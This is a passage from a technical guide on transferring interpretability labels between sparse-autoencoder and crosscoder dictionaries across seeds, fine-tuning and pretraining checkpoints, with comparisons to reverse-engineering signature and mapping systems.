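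The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the chat model's activations along some direction and 0.5 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 1. In the chat model, a contribution of size $n$ leaves an error of $(1-n)^2$ and adds a penalty of $n$, so the total is lowest at $n = 0.5$. In the base model, the total is $(0.5-n)^2 + n$, which is lowest at $n = 0$. The base direction disappears, $\Delta_i$ is 1, and the latent looks like something that chat training created, although the base model already had the feature at half the strength.

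The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a feature of both models by separate latents. One shared latent with directions of length 1 in both models adds 2 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with a direction of length 1, add 1 each, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. This is the worse error for an annotator, because the old label stays on the base-only latent and appears lost, while someone writes a new label for the chat-only latent, which represents the same feature.

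Minder and colleagues detect these errors by finding the multiple of a latent's contribution in the chat model that best fits the base model's activations. They then divide this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's own activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat contribution is 0.5, so the multiples are 1 and 2 and the ratio is 0.5, which is the feature's true relative strength. Repeating the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and using the part it did reconstruct reveals decoupling.

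A crosscoder trained with the standard penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents. Many of them had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5. The crosscoder also contained pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK's limit on the number of active latents. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short direction to zero, and two copies of a feature use up two of the allowed active latents where one shared latent would use one. With about 100 latents active per token in both designs, the BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer apparently chat-only latents than the penalty crosscoder, but more genuine ones. These had error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that didn't overlap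 with those of shared latents. They included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

This complicates the choice of design. When the goal was to get the same latents in a second training run, most of the evidence on ordinary dictionaries favoured ReLU with a penalty, but in a crosscoder the same penalty blurs the line between old and new latents. Anyone who already has a penalized crosscoder can still compute the ratios and look for a latent with the same direction in the other checkpoint before marking a label as lost.

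### Following latents through pretraining

Pretraining changes a model much more than fine-tuning does, because nearly everything the model represents forms during pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in accuracy or in the activations. For example, Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

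Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually increased the prediction loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the loss increased by about 0.35 and more latents were dead.

Among the latents that mattered for grammar, those from early in training tended to detect particular tokens, while later ones tended to detect broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. New latents continued to become important after accuracy had stopped improving. In BLOOM, some early latents were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "that", and later ones increasingly covered several languages. A few Pythia latents seemed to matter early and late in training but not in between. Most of these were hard to interpret and responded to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks, so a label that disappears and comes back may be unreliable.

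Bayazit and colleagues wrote these descriptions by hand and acknowledge that the process is partly subjective. They also found latents from the earliest checkpoints harder to interpret.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders on snapshots from pretraining. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex patterns formed later.

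*Learning to Read Out* explains how the design lets a latent be active at some checkpoints and silent at others. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times the length of its direction there exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the direction's length grows from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6 over three checkpoints. On a token with an activation of 2, the products are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, so the latent is active from the second checkpoint on. On a token with an activation of 1, it is active only at the third. As the direction grows, the latent therefore becomes active on its strongest examples first and on weaker ones later, so a label based on the final checkpoint may be too broad for earlier ones.

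Ge and colleagues also replaced the standard penalty with one that levels off for large contributions, so it doesn't keep shrinking them. The penalty still rises almost in proportion to the size of small contributions, so a feature that is weak at one checkpoint could still disappear there.

### Thirty-two checkpoints in one dictionary

*Learning to Read Out*, from October 2026, applies this design to 32 checkpoints at once. The training data are the rows of the unembedding matrix, one for each token in the vocabulary, so no text is needed. The table compares three approaches for Pythia-160M, all with 8,192 latents.

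| Approach | Variance explained | Latents active per row | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for all 32 checkpoints | 0.78 | 204 | 403 million |
| A separate dictionary for each checkpoint | 0.73–0.82 | 925–1,150 | 12.6 million each |
| One dictionary for the final checkpoint | 0.79 on that checkpoint | 1,088 | 12.6 million |

The joint dictionary fits about as well as the separate ones with roughly a fifth of the active latents. It has as many parameters as the 32 separate dictionaries combined, so the common numbering adds no parameters if a team would have trained all 32 anyway. The separate dictionaries made only a third as many passes over the data, though, which may account for some of the difference in active latents. The dictionary for the final checkpoint is by far the smallest, but it fails on early checkpoints.

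Explained variance somewhat overstates how good the joint dictionary is. A larger version with 24,576 latents explains 92% of the variance, but it has 1.21 billion parameters, nearly as many as the about 1.24 billion numbers in the 32 matrices. The test data were also the training data. In the smaller version, replacing the real unembedding matrix at the final checkpoint with its reconstruction raised the loss by 3.76 per token, a very large increase, mainly because the scores had the wrong scale.

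A test on eight checkpoints left out of training is more reassuring. The researchers interpolated the weights for each from the neighbouring checkpoints, and the smaller dictionary reconstructed these matrices almost as well as those it had trained on. All eight checkpoints came from step 10,000 or later, after the period of fastest change.

The life history of an individual latent depends heavily on the researcher's choices:

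- **The penalty.** In the smaller Pythia-160M dictionary, fewer than 1% of latents counted as persistent through training when the penalty weight was 0.3. At 1.8, 83% did.
- **The checkpoints.** In a Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of latents were strong early and then decayed. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%, even though the model was the same.

Changing only the seed moved these shares by about one percentage point. The totals agree well across seeds, but this doesn't show that each run found the same latents. A record that a feature died early in training should include the penalty and the list of checkpoints.

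### Linking separate dictionaries step by step

The alternative is to train a dictionary for each checkpoint and link its latents to those of the next. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues did this in *Features have life history. And we should care* (May 2026) for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using seven checkpoints and four layers of each model. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they ran 20,000 tokens through both, correlated the activations of every latent in one dictionary with those of every latent in the other, and chose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. They accepted a link only if its correlation was at least 0.5, and a chain of accepted links is called a lineage.

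Correlating activations works better than comparing directions for matching latents across pretraining checkpoints. At step 1,000, the latents that lasted already had activity patterns resembling their final ones, but the cosines between their directions and their final directions were still close to those of random pairs. A matcher based on decoder cosines would have missed them. The comparison is a little circular, since these latents were classed as lasting because their activity stayed correlated.

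Few lineages lasted long. Among the latents alive at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, the quarter with the broadest activity had a 43% chance of lasting unbroken to the end of training, and the narrowest quarter had a 0.6% chance. Labels for specific subjects belong mostly to narrow latents. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 "persistent carriers", broad latents with stable links at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. Removing all 51 raised the loss by 0.90, but nearly all of the effect came from 19 that had unclear labels or responded to encoding debris. Removing the 32 with clear labels together had almost no effect.

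Many of these lineages probably broke because of the dictionaries rather than changes in the model. Each dictionary was trained on at most about 256,000 tokens, far fewer than the 5 million that were already too few in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on a different model. Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with other seeds and with longer training, and the number of carriers changed by at most 12% between seeds, but this again compares only totals. Linking two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint by the same rule would show how many links break when the model doesn't change.

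Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each link is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a chain of $n$ links is intact with probability $p^n$. At 95% per link,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so about 40% of labels carried through ten steps end up on the wrong latent or on none. At 90% per link, only 35% of the chains stay intact. To keep 95% of them, each link has to be right about 99.5% of the time.

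Assuming that link errors are independent is pessimistic if the same latents keep linking incorrectly. Suppose 90% of latents always link correctly and the other 10% do so half the time. The average is again 95%, but about 90% of ten-step chains survive. The assumption can also be optimistic, when a single bad checkpoint breaks a whole group of chains. In the deepest layer that Stecher and colleagues studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and no carrier survived there.

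A wrong link is harder to notice than a missing one because the chain continues from the wrong latent, and all later links can be correct and have high scores. Even a chain of plausible links can drift, since two successive correlations of 0.5 are compatible with a correlation of −0.5 between the first latent and the last. Comparing the first and last latents directly takes little compute and catches both problems, provided the model hasn't changed too much in between. A crosscoder has no chain, so its matching errors don't accumulate, though a latent's meaning can still drift gradually across checkpoints.

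### What joint training costs

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one A100 GPU, and about 12 hours for three checkpoints. Each checkpoint has to process all 400 million training tokens. They expect difficulties with models above 7 billion parameters when there are many checkpoints. Training on unembedding weights avoids running the models, but the dictionary for Pythia-6.9B still has 8.6 billion parameters, more than the model.

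A bigger problem is that the list of checkpoints is fixed when training starts. Adding one requires training a new crosscoder, which numbers its latents in a different order. A team that retrains on all the checkpoints so far after each of ten releases trains on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 checkpoints' worth of data instead of 10. After each retraining, the team must also match the new dictionary to the old one, and some latents will have no match because the new run didn't reproduce them.

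With the interpolated weights in *Learning to Read Out*, a team can add a checkpoint without changing any numbers, but only one between two existing checkpoints. A team could also keep the numbers by starting from the old crosscoder's weights, adding an encoder and decoder for the new checkpoint, and continuing training, much as researchers do with a single-model dictionary after fine-tuning. Stecher and colleagues mention an earlier study that passed weights from one checkpoint's dictionary to the next to keep the numbers.

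If the team does train from scratch, it can still carry each label over with a single uncertain match, however many releases have passed. Every new crosscoder includes the first checkpoint, which has the original labels, so the team can match the newest crosscoder's latents directly to the first crosscoder's, using only their activations and directions on that checkpoint.

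## Testing whether a label still fits after the transfer

A match between two latents is only tentative evidence of where an old label should go. The table lists ways to test whether the label still fits, ordered from least to most effort.

| Check | What it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similar directions | only the weights of the two dictionaries | latents that are active on different tokens |
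| Similar activations on the same inputs | running the model as far as the dictionaries' layer | latents that add different directions |
| Similar contributions at that layer | the same run, plus the directions | small differences that later layers magnify |
| Same effect on the output when removed | running the later layers again for every latent | whether the label was right to begin with |
| Old label predicts the new latent's activations | many calls to a language model for every label | whether the model uses the latent for anything |

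Only the label prediction tests the label itself. The other checks compare the two latents and support the label indirectly, because a description of one latent should also fit another that behaves the same way.

### Removing a latent and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, from November 2026, Karl Li tested whether matched latents have the same effect on a model. He used two image models, DINOv2 from Meta and SigLIP from Google. Both cut an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch at every layer, so a dictionary works as it does for text. His output test has three steps:

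1. Subtract one latent's contribution from every activation at the dictionary's layer, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes.
2. Do the same, separately, with the latent's match in a dictionary trained from another seed.
3. Compare the two changes on images that neither dictionary saw in training.

If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the output error is

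$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over the images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as strongly has an error of exactly 0.25.

Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each dictionary, and matched them one to one with the latents of the other four by decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. A match is strong if its encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7.

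| Setting | Latents per dictionary | Pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 |

No weak match passed in these settings, but 11% to 41% of the strong ones failed. Paulo and Belrose use almost the same condition to count a latent as shared, so their 30% figure for Llama 3 8B may overstate how many latents do the same job in both dictionaries. Language models could behave differently from image models here.

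Li chose the 0.25 bound. With a bound of 0.1, the share would be 7.5% for DINOv2 layer 6 and 61% for layer 11. With a bound of 0.5, it would be 16.3% for layer 6 and 75% for layer 11.

Three controls show that pairs almost never pass by chance:

- **Random directions.** Li trained dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.
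- **Artificial activations.** He trained others on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations. One pair in 2,560 passed for DINOv2 layer 11 and none for SigLIP. He did not run this control for DINOv2 layer 6.
- **Shuffled matches.** He kept the real dictionaries but gave each latent another latent's match. None of 4,608 pairs passed.

Li also checked whether splitting explained the failures. He fitted a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's latents to each old latent's contribution and removed that sum instead of the single match. This raised the number of passes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852, and at most 11 weak matches passed in any setting. So in these dictionaries, most latents without a good match had not split into parts that add up to the original.

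*How Small Can We Go?* (2026), a study of how compressing stored activations affects dictionary training, includes a check of this kind that takes less work. It predicts an old latent's activations from those of its best-correlated partners and counts the latent as recovered if the prediction explains more than 81% of the variance on held-out tokens. With random partners, at most 0.12% of latents were recovered.

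### Predicting the result at the layer

The output test is slow because the later layers have to run again for each latent. For DINOv2 layer 6, the test took Li 1.08 seconds per pair, while comparing the two contributions at the layer took 0.01 seconds. He therefore tried two rules for predicting which pairs would pass the test.

The cosine rule predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds in a separate development setting. In the three main settings the rule was wrong on 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs, or at most 3.4%. In 189 of these 209 errors, it rejected a pair that passed.

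The layer rule compares what the two latents add to the activations. Let $z$ and $z'$ be their activations on a token and $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{d}'$ their directions, both of length 1. The layer error has the same form as the output error:

$$\frac{\sum\|z'\mathbf{d}'-z\,\mathbf{d}\|^2}{\sum z^2} = \frac{\sum z^2+\sum z'^2-2c\sum zz'}{\sum z^2} = 1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first, and $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations. The rule predicts a pass when the error is at most 0.25. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.98$ and $\rho = 0.90$,

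$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 = 0.236,$$

and the rule predicts a pass. With $c = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.80$, the error is 0.464 and it predicts a failure, although the decoder cosine alone would satisfy the cosine rule.

For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. The product $c\rho$ must therefore be at least 0.87. At the usual decoder cosine cut-off of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens.

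The layer rule was wrong on 34, 23 and 34 pairs, or at most 1.3%. One pair that it got wrong on three separate sets of images had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so the later layers had magnified a modest difference. Li suggests accepting the prediction where the two rules agree and running the output test where they don't. This would send only 37 to 68 pairs per setting to the output test and leave 13 to 27 wrong predictions.

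After seeing the main results, Li added the layer rule, the shuffled matches, the other two bounds and a second sample of latents. The layer rule may therefore fit chance patterns in the data. It kept its advantage on the second sample, with 32 to 38 errors against 58 to 63 for the cosine rule, but those latents came from the same dictionaries.

Li had fixed the 0.25 bound, the other two controls, the cosine rule and three comparisons in advance. In the first comparison, matched pairs clearly passed more often than control pairs. The second was whether the output test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other more than they agreed with the cosine rule, by a set margin. They did in one setting, where a single pair made the difference, but not on new images. Li could not carry out the third comparison, which concerned the names of latents.

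A pair can also pass when the old label describes the new latent badly. Suppose the old latent is active on only one token, with an activation of 10. The new latent has the same direction and the same activation on that token, but it also has an activation of 1 on each of 20 other tokens. The layer error is 20 / 100 = 0.2, so the layer rule predicts a pass. But the old label may fit only one of the 21 tokens where the new latent is active.

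### Scoring a label on held-out text

Automatic scoring tests a label by giving it to a language model and checking how well the model can predict where the latent is active. There are three common versions:

- **Detection.** The model reads several excerpts and decides which of them contain a token that activates the latent.
- **Fuzzing.** The excerpts have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
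- **Simulation.** The model predicts how strongly the latent is active, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. This costs more than the other two.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced fuzzing, gives the example of a label for the "tight end" position in American football. The scoring model should accept an excerpt in which "tight end" is marked before a player's name and reject one about coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked.

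Researchers normally score a label on the latent for which they wrote it. To test a transfer, they can give the scoring model the old label together with excerpts chosen by the new latent's activity. Suppose the model accepts 45 of 50 excerpts that activate the new latent and 10 of 50 that don't. Because the answers are only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the two success rates:

$$\frac{0.90+0.80}{2} = 0.85.$$

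Guessing would give 0.5. With only 100 excerpts the standard error is about 0.035, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.88 means little.

The equal numbers also make the label look more precise than it is in ordinary text. If one excerpt in 100 activates the latent, a model with these success rates would correctly accept about 0.9% of all excerpts and wrongly accept 19.8%, so only about 4% of the excerpts it accepted would activate the latent.

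*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, spread over ten levels of activation strength, and 50 random ones. Including the weaker levels helps to catch latents that agree only on their strongest examples. At five excerpts per call, each label takes 20 calls, so testing the roughly 39,000 labels that would carry over between Paulo and Belrose's two Llama dictionaries would take about 780,000 calls.

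Delisle and Tan used separate sets of articles, of about 500,000 tokens per set, for writing and testing their labels. One language model wrote the labels and another tested them, and then the two swapped roles. They also used harder negative examples, which are excerpts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active.

Hard negatives are especially useful after a transfer because the most likely mistake is to put the label on a close neighbour of the right latent. A vague label such as "legal text" would score well against random excerpts whether the latent responds to contract clauses or court rulings. *SAEExplainer* (2026) measured how often different latents among 2,000 for Llama-3.1-8B receive confusingly similar descriptions. The collision rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's descriptions and 3.7% for descriptions from the paper's own method.

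Moving to a larger dictionary makes the test harder to pass. *FADE* (2025) points out that a slightly inaccurate description can still work for a latent in a small dictionary but fail for the corresponding latent in a larger one, where each latent is narrower.

Label scores from different setups aren't comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. A team should therefore score the label on both the old and new latents, with the same models and the same kind of excerpts, instead of comparing the new score with a published one.

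### Plausible labels for untrained networks

A high score shows that a label describes when a latent is active, but not that the model learned anything corresponding to the latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training dictionaries on language models with random weights.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, they compared the trained model with three random versions: the model's actual starting weights, fully re-randomized weights, and weights re-randomized everywhere except in the layers that read and write tokens. As a further control, they replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token occurred. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents per dictionary and scored them by fuzzing.

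For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control with fresh random inputs scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the overlap grew with model size.

Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' latents were simpler, measured by how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as latents came to respond to more than particular words, while latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A network with random weights still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a latent can pick out "yellow" even though the network has learned nothing about colours.

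They argue that a high average score isn't enough evidence that dictionaries of trained models capture more than this, but they don't claim that the dictionaries capture nothing more.

A good score for a carried label is weaker evidence when the label names a word than when it names a meaning. A stricter test of the label "bank, as in finance" would use excerpts about river banks as negative examples, because a latent that detects only the word would fail it.

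### Whether labels survive

Li predicted in his third comparison that latents that passed the output test would keep their names more often than latents that failed. He named a latent after a type of object if at least half of the latent's total activity in COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, fell on objects of that type. In the three settings, only 3, 18 and 65 of the 640 sampled latents qualified for a name, and some of those lost their names on a second set of images. No setting had the minimum of fifty named pairs per group that Li had required.

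Where both latents of a pair had names, the names agreed for all 201 passing pairs and for 29 of the 30 failing pairs. This is limited evidence that names survive even when the effect on the output differs, because the pairs come from at most 64 sampled latents and the names are so broad that those of two latents for different parts of a dog would agree.

Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They found that matched latents usually had similar descriptions when the decoder cosine was high. GPT-4.1 wrote each description from the ten excerpts in 100,000 texts that activated the latent most strongly. Descriptions can also agree when the cosine is fairly low. The descriptions of two latents for the word "yellow" scored 9 out of 10 for similarity, but the pair was in the second-highest of five cosine bands, where the cosine is at most 0.58. A cosine cut-off of 0.7 can therefore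 discard a label that still fits.

These ratings compare two new labels, which isn't quite the same as testing whether an old label still fits. Descriptions based on the ten strongest excerpts can also agree when the latents differ on weaker ones. There is no baseline for how similar two descriptions of the same latent would be if the model wrote them from different excerpts.

Other studies compare descriptions across the layers of one model. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, had a language model judge whether Neuronpedia's descriptions of matched latents in Gemma 2 meant the same thing. Almost none did in the early layers, but the share rose after the tenth layer. Matched latents in the early layers were sometimes active together, though, so the descriptions disagreed more than the activations did. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder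 Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a similar test and repeats every evaluation five times because the language model's ratings fluctuate.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model around a sparse autoencoder with penalties of different strengths. Every latent it reports kept the same index number at each strength. Using newly written labels, a language model picked the right excerpt out of five more often than chance, but the study did not test labels written before the fine-tuning.

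The direct experiment is to write labels for one dictionary, carry them to another by matching, and score them there on held-out text. Nobody appears to have published it, but a team can run it on its own dictionaries with three scores per label. The numbers below are invented.

| Label | Old label on old latent | Old label on new latent | New label on new latent | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
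| legal citations | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | keep the label |
| contract clauses | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | use the new label, and check the match |
| error messages | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 | replace the label, which was poor from the start |
| recipe ingredients | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.57 | leave the new latent unlabelled |

The loss for "error messages" would look like a failed transfer without the first score. A researcher also needs the third score to tell whether the "recipe ingredients" label was wrong for the new latent or the latent was hard to describe with any label.

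Scoring a random sample of 400 labels, rather than all of them, is enough to estimate what share still fit after the transfer, to within about five percentage points. This takes about 24,000 calls.

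## Recording annotations so that they can be carried again

An analyst who files a note only under a function's address has to work out again which function it belongs to when the next build arrives. Filing the note under an identifier that survives recompilation as well saves much of that work. Reverse engineers use identifiers that a tool computes from a function's code, and numbers that people assign and update by hand. Latents have no such identifier, so researchers have tried to make separate training runs produce matching latents.

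### Identifiers computed from the code

IDA's signature system, FLIRT, recognises library functions, which made up about half of a typical program in Hex-Rays' own analysis. According to Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, a signature holds the first 32 bytes of a function, with wildcards for bytes that the linker or loader fills in, such as the addresses of called functions. When several functions share a pattern, IDA tries more evidence in this order:

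1. a checksum of the bytes from the 33rd up to the next wildcard
2. one later byte on which the functions differ
3. the name of a function that they call

`strupr` and `strlwr`, which change text to upper and lower case, differ only in whether they call `toupper` or `tolower`, so IDA has to recognise the called function first and return to the caller in a later pass. The functions `remove` and `unlink` have identical code, so whoever makes the signature file chooses which names to keep by editing a text file. Hex-Rays considers a wrong name worse than a missing one, so it leaves out functions shorter than 4 bytes unless they refer to an external name.

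Analysts can also make signatures from their own work. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes exporting the functions an analyst has already identified to a signature file and applying it to the next release, if the compiler settings haven't changed much. The signature contains little more than the function's name, and IDA displays the matched function as library code.

In an example from Google Cloud, a script generated 1,754 patterns from an analyzed program. Removing 18 conflicts left 1,718 patterns, which suggests that two functions lost their signatures in each conflict. Applying the resulting file to a stripped copy of the same program renamed most of its functions, though a later build would be a harder test.

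Binary Ninja, a disassembler made by Vector35, has a newer format called WARP that covers the whole function. Vector35's *WARP* (2024) gives the recipe:

1. In each block, replace every instruction that contains an address inside the program with zeros, and drop instructions that do nothing.
2. Hash the remaining bytes of each block.
3. Sort the block hashes by address and hash the list. The result is the function's GUID, a 128-bit identifier.

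Because the calls are zeroed, a function keeps its GUID when the functions it calls move. The placeholders `check_read` and `check_write` in the radio program would share one GUID. WARP also stores each function's callers, callees and neighbours in the file, and the callers would distinguish these two.

According to Binary Ninja's *WARP*, a match transfers names, types, variables and comments. When several functions fit, the user chooses one from a list. The match must be exact, and even a different choice of register changes a function's GUID, so an analyst still needs a diffing tool for functions that have changed. *binfold* (trumank, 2025) reports using a hash based on WARP's to carry 102,520 names to a program with 190,396 functions, or 54%. It doesn't report how many of those matches were correct.

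A signature can also look unique only because the collection is small. Binary Ninja's *Get Back To WARP* (2025) reports that after the developers enlarged their bundled signature collection, one test program had fewer matches than before. Functions that had seemed unique now had the same signatures as others, and the names they lost had been wrong. An analyst who exports signatures for 200 annotated functions should therefore check that each signature occurs only once among all the functions of the annotated build.

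Both systems are still in development. Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.3 Beta is live* lists FLIRT 2.0, which can also name data by following references from recognised code. WARP has been on by default since Binary Ninja 5.1, released in 2025, and has a public server for sharing signatures. Binary Ninja is retiring SigKit, its earlier format. Because formats change, it is safer to keep the annotated databases too, so that a tool can generate new signatures from them.

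### Numbers that people issue

Until late 2025, Minecraft's developer, Mojang, obfuscated the game's Java edition, replacing the names of classes, methods and fields with letters that changed in every version. Players who write modifications ("mods") for the game therefore needed identifiers that stayed the same when the code changed.

Fabric, a project that makes tools for mods, kept two lists. Intermediary gave each item a permanent number, and Yarn gave the number a readable name. In an example from Fabric (2025), the class for a monster called the creeper might be `brc` in one version. Intermediary lists it as `class_1548`, and Yarn as `CreeperEntity`. Volunteers could therefore improve a name without changing the number. Mods used the numbers, so a mod could keep working in later versions if the code it relied on hadn't changed much.

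NeoForged's *What are Mappings* describes another group of tools that work similarly. The class for the game world was named `bwp` in version 1.17 and `cad` in 1.18, but its number remained `C_1596_`.

Fabric Wiki's *Updating Yarn and intermediary to a new Minecraft version*, a guide from 2020, explains how volunteers processed a release:

1. A volunteer loads the old and new versions into a program called Matcher, which pairs what it can.
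2. Matcher marks each item green (matched), yellow (doubtful) or red (unmatched).
3. The volunteer pairs the red classes by hand, runs the automatic matching again, and then works through the fields and methods.
4. The volunteer saves all the pairs in a file that stays with the project.
5. Another program, Stitch, uses the file to pass the old numbers on and issues new numbers for the remaining items.

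According to the guide, the automatic matching produces false positives in the single digits. The volunteer spends most of their time on the red and yellow items, such as groups of nearly identical compiler-generated methods.

When Mojang removed an item, its number had no match in the new list. New numbers come from one global counter, even when two versions branch from the same predecessor, so an old number shouldn't be reused for an unrelated item. NeoForged's example seems to follow the same rule, since number 2 is dropped and the next new item gets 4.

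Merged methods were harder to handle. If Mojang combined two methods, the new method inherited two numbers, and the volunteer had to choose one. Mods that used the other number would presumably have stopped working.

Intermediary has ended because Mojang stopped obfuscating its names. Minecraft (2025) announced in its notes for the first test release of version 26.1 that all later builds would be unobfuscated. In December, Fabric (2025) said it planned to stop updating Intermediary and Yarn after version 1.21.11, and Fabric (2026) confirmed that 26.1 has no mappings. Yarn had run for more than nine years and had 261 contributors. Few reverse engineers can expect a vendor to publish its names, but any team can copy the practice of keeping a counter and saving a match file for each release.

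### Training dictionaries to agree

A hash of a latent's weights can confirm that two people are using the same latent of the same dictionary, but it can't find that latent in a retrained dictionary, because retraining changes the weights and even a slight change produces a completely different hash. Researchers have therefore tried to make training more repeatable.

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal dictionaries, which tie the directions to archetypes, reference points derived from the activations, so that separate runs can differ less. According to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Brzozowski and Chung later traced the measured stability to the initialization and the metric.

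Some geometry shows how much a shared starting point can contribute. Suppose a latent starts from the same direction $\mathbf{u}$ in two runs, and each run turns it by an angle $\theta$ for unrelated reasons. The two final directions are $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{p}$ and $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{q}$. In a space with many dimensions, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the decoder cosine is about

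$$\cos^2\theta.$$

If two runs start from the same direction and each turns it by 30 degrees, the cosine between their final directions is 0.75, which passes the usual cut-off of 0.7 even though the runs have learned nothing in common. A researcher can detect this by also comparing each final direction with its starting direction. If that cosine is about 0.87, as it is at 30 degrees, the 0.75 is only weak evidence that the model has such a feature.

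Other methods change the training rule. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Chen and others that groups latents by how often they should be active, then adjusts their thresholds to reach those rates. According to Li, Choi and others optimize the latent activations for each input and add a penalty to training.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* makes the numbering of latents meaningful. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and so do successively larger groups that include them, up to the full dictionary. Swapping latent 1 with latent 4,000 would make the early reconstructions worse. If the groups grow by more than one latent at a time, the order of the latents added at each step is still arbitrary.

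Agreement can cost reconstruction, as it did on GPT-2, where ReLU dictionaries reproduced better than TopK ones but explained less of the variance.

Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary avoided most of this drawback. When they built one from the least reproducible latents instead, it remained much worse after the same brief training, and one built from randomly selected latents fell in between. Reproducible latents were therefore the better starting point, at least on this model. Some of them became less reproducible during that training, which the researchers interpret as a sign that less stable directions can still help reconstruction.

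### Starting from the old dictionary

A team that mainly wants to keep its labels can start the new dictionary from the old one. The shared starting point is then deliberate. For a larger dictionary on the same model, the procedure could be:

1. Copy the old encoder rows, thresholds and directions into the same positions.
2. Add new latents after the last old number.
3. Train only the new latents, so that they learn what the old ones leave out.

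In a ReLU dictionary, the activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ depends only on the input and on latent $i$'s own row and threshold. If the team changes none of these, every old latent is active on the same tokens as before and its label still fits.

TopK dictionaries lack this guarantee because a new latent can displace an old one. Suppose a dictionary keeps two latents per token, and the old ones score 5, 3 and 1. A new latent that scores 4 replaces the one that scored 3. The team can avoid this by setting separate limits for the old and new latents.

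Freezing the old latents also preserves their flaws. A broad latent that should have split remains broad, and new latents can only add corrections to it. To measure the effect, the team can train a dictionary of the same size from scratch on the same text and compare the two dictionaries' explained variance.

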